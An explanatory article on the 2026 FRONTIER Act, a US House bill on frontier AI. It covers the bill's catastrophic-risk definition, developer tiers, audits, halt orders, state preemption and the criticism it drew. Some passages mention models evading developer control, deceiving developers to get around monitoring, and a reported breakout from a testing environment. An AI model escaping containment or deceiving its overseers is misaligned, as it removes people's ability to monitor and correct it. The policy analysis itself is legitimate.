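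On 4 June 2026 the two released a draft of the Great American AI Act for public comment. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper noted that the draft also covered fraud deterrence and energy use in data centres. Its rules for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, relied on private audits after training. IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that no federal agency could have blocked a model's release.

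Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte introduced the rules for frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists Trahan, two more Republicans and two more Democrats as its other sponsors. The bill left out the draft's provisions on fraud.

### What counts as a catastrophe

In the text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a very harmful incident. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also do one of these things:

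1. It gives someone help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
2. It acts with no meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The third item is the danger that Obernolte left out of his 2023 op-ed. The definition applies whether or not the model is sentient or malicious, so it avoids the weakness in his earlier argument about parrots. Human extinction and an accident that injured 51 people would both meet the threshold, and the bill has no separate category for extinction.

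### What developers would have to do

The duties grow with the size of the company, and each level adds to the one before.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report on each new model it deploys; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; pay for a yearly audit; report regularly on risks from its internal use of models |
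| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | Hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a licensed private body, to assess its safety measures |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system and could raise these thresholds but not lower them. Barring the Under Secretary from lowering them may be a mistake, because better training methods could let a company build an equally dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations.

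A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had happened. Such incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

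The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, while the IVO judges whether that framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. A company could therefore pass the audit by following a weak framework. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, but each company would choose its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The IVO must report at least every six months and can recommend corrections, to which the company must respond within 14 days. The bill does not expressly require the company to make the corrections, though a summary of the findings would become public.

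Under the bill, a company's precautions are "good enough" if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Obernolte wrote in 2023 that AI's benefits would probably far outweigh its downsides, and his bill would have outsiders check the balance of benefits and catastrophic risk at each of the largest companies.

Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits, and an IVO values a human life at $10 million. A one-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths has an expected cost of $10 billion (0.001 × 1,000,000 × $10 million), so the model passes. The same chance of killing all 8 billion people has an expected cost of $80 trillion, so the model fails. It would fail even if the chance of extinction were one in a million, because the expected cost would still be $80 billion. The bill doesn't set a dollar value for a life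 or a method for estimating the probability, so two honest IVOs could reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

### The power to stop a model

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The process has several steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer first gets a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent.
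2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with written findings, for 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the current facts.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in federal court in Washington, but it stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise.

Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully break an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. The bill would also bar any other official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on these grounds by any other route.

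The bill is a large change for Obernolte. In 2023 he called Congress's authority to order a halt "really quite limited" and objected to shifting responsibility to the executive branch. His bill would let a Cabinet member halt work on a particular model. It still follows his rule that lawmakers should name a harm before regulating it, because its definition of catastrophic risk names the harm.

### Which harms the bill reaches

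The bill's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover a scammer who clones a grandchild's voice and takes $40,000 from a pensioner. It includes theft by false pretence only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here a person is in charge. The loss is also far too small. Even if a single fraud had caused all $893 million of the AI-related losses that the FBI counted for 2025, it would have fallen below the threshold.

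The bill does not cover a fake recording of a candidate, even if it changes the result of an election, because the recording injures nobody and destroys no property. Nor does the bill cover most privacy breaches. A developer would not have to report that someone had used its model to re-aggregate anonymous records and expose a patient's diagnosis. It would have to report an intruder who accessed the model's weights, but not one who accessed only users' conversations.

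The bill's damage threshold is "more than" $1 billion, so an AI-aided cyberattack that costs exactly $1 billion would not meet it. The bill would cover a $1.2 billion attack that the model ran without meaningful human oversight. If people ran the attack, the bill would cover it only if the model helped them make a cyber weapon in a way that was not publicly available. A fall in the victim's share price doesn't count towards the total, and a thousand separate attacks costing $1.2 million each might not count as one incident.

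A developer has 72 hours to report losing control of a model, even if the model does no damage, because the bill counts any loss of control as a critical safety incident. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", however, so a company could argue that a brief escape from a test did not qualify. If the company is in the largest group, the Under Secretary could order a new assessment after the escape.

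The bill therefore covers loss of control even before anyone gets hurt, but it usually doesn't cover privacy, misinformation and fraud, the harms Obernolte had discussed most. It mainly leaves those to existing federal law and the states. States could still enforce general laws, regulate people and businesses that use AI, and protect children. A state ban on election deepfakes would probably survive if it applied to the people who made or spread them, a big difference from the 2025 moratorium.

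The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, and incident reporting. The sponsors aimed this clause at laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The clause covers fewer subjects than the June draft but has no expiry date. It may also leave a gap in incident reporting, because it bars new state requirements for any AI model, while the federal requirement covers only frontier models.

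### Why he moved

Obernolte's own explanation is brief. When he released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, he said that AI was "advancing rapidly" and that the draft would protect Americans from "emerging risks" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). When he introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, he again said that AI was "advancing rapidly" but referred to "catastrophic risk" instead of "emerging risks" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). He did not mention extinction or superintelligence in either statement.

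His Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin put more weight on recent events. In June she had talked about China and the patchwork of state laws, but in July she cited that week's breakout from a developer's testing environment and said such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

The breakout came too late to explain why Obernolte wrote the bill, though it may have won the bill more attention. The June draft already defined catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The power to halt a model may have been added later, but that section is about 16 pages long in a text dated 22 July, so the sponsors probably started drafting it before that week.

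More capable models are a better explanation, at least for Trahan. According to LawAI, a legal research group, she wrote that the cyber capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had motivated her to support the draft. By then, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. He needed one because most bills, unlike the budget bill that had included the moratorium, need some votes from the minority party to pass the Senate. He wanted preemption before he had a partner, which suggests that he agreed to strong rules on catastrophic risk partly to get her support. He may have wanted some of those rules anyway, but his public statements don't show to what extent.

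The new state laws help explain why the bargain covered catastrophic risk rather than privacy or fraud. The laws he wanted to replace in California, New York and Illinois regulated frontier models, and they also gave him provisions to copy. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, and cites state bills as examples. IAPP noted that the White House had also started to favour vetting advanced models. That shift made such a bill politically safer for a member of the Republican leadership.

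Industry wanted a single national rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, estimated that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The association also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which only 131 became law.

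These figures are a poor argument for the FRONTIER Act in particular, because it would leave most of those laws in place. The association was also not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill on 28 July. Companies would get one set of rules on catastrophic risk, but in return they would face audits, incident reports and a possible government shutdown order. Industry's wishes therefore explain the preemption clause better than they explain the bill's other 70 pages.

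### Criticism and the November revision

Critics of the June draft focused on preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, as saying that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". She said the draft would sacrifice laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection. The July bill addresses much of this criticism by expressly protecting all three kinds of state law, as long as they do not regulate how developers build models.

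Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, thought the July bill was better than the draft but still opposed its preemption clause. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. This is slightly too strong, since any member of the public, including an employee, could confidentially report a critical safety incident. But an employee who saw a company ignoring its own framework couldn't use that channel unless an incident followed, and the bill doesn't protect employees from being fired for reporting. The June draft did include whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so the sponsors removed something useful.

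In September a coalition that included ARI wrote to Senate leaders that the most advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". ARI (2026) and the other groups asked for binding safety standards set by the government and for states to keep the right to go further. The FRONTIER Act only partly meets the first request, because companies would still choose their own risk thresholds.

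Other safety advocates were more enthusiastic. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI companies, had disliked parts of the June draft but called the new bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement on Capitol Releases. Purser praised its auditing rules and narrower preemption. AVERI has an interest in auditing, but ARI, which has less at stake, also welcomed the independent assessments.

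The sponsors' main reply to critics was that an imperfect bill could pass. Democrat Suhas Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill "not perfect", and argued that Congress needed something it could enact before the end of the year. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August he was seeking a September committee vote and new language on containment, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Republican Scott Franklin responded to concerns that regulation would burden start-ups by pointing out that the heaviest duties depend on how much a company spends on AI.

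Later events have weakened the argument about speed. The bill was still in committee in early September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte's bill will expire in early January 2027 if Congress does not pass it. Democrats will control the next House, so he will have less power over the terms of a new version.

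On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of "her updated" FRONTIER Act, as reproduced by Targeted News Service. The update would change the preemption clause so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, also describe the revision as Trahan's and call it the least prescriptive of three serious bills on frontier AI.

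It is unclear whether Obernolte supports this version. With a floor, he would lose most of what he spent months trying to get, because California could again demand more from developers than Congress does. Backing it anyway would be good evidence that he now wants rules on catastrophic risk for their own sake. Opposing it would be weaker evidence that he doesn't, since he could take the danger seriously and still think one national rule is the best way to deal with it.
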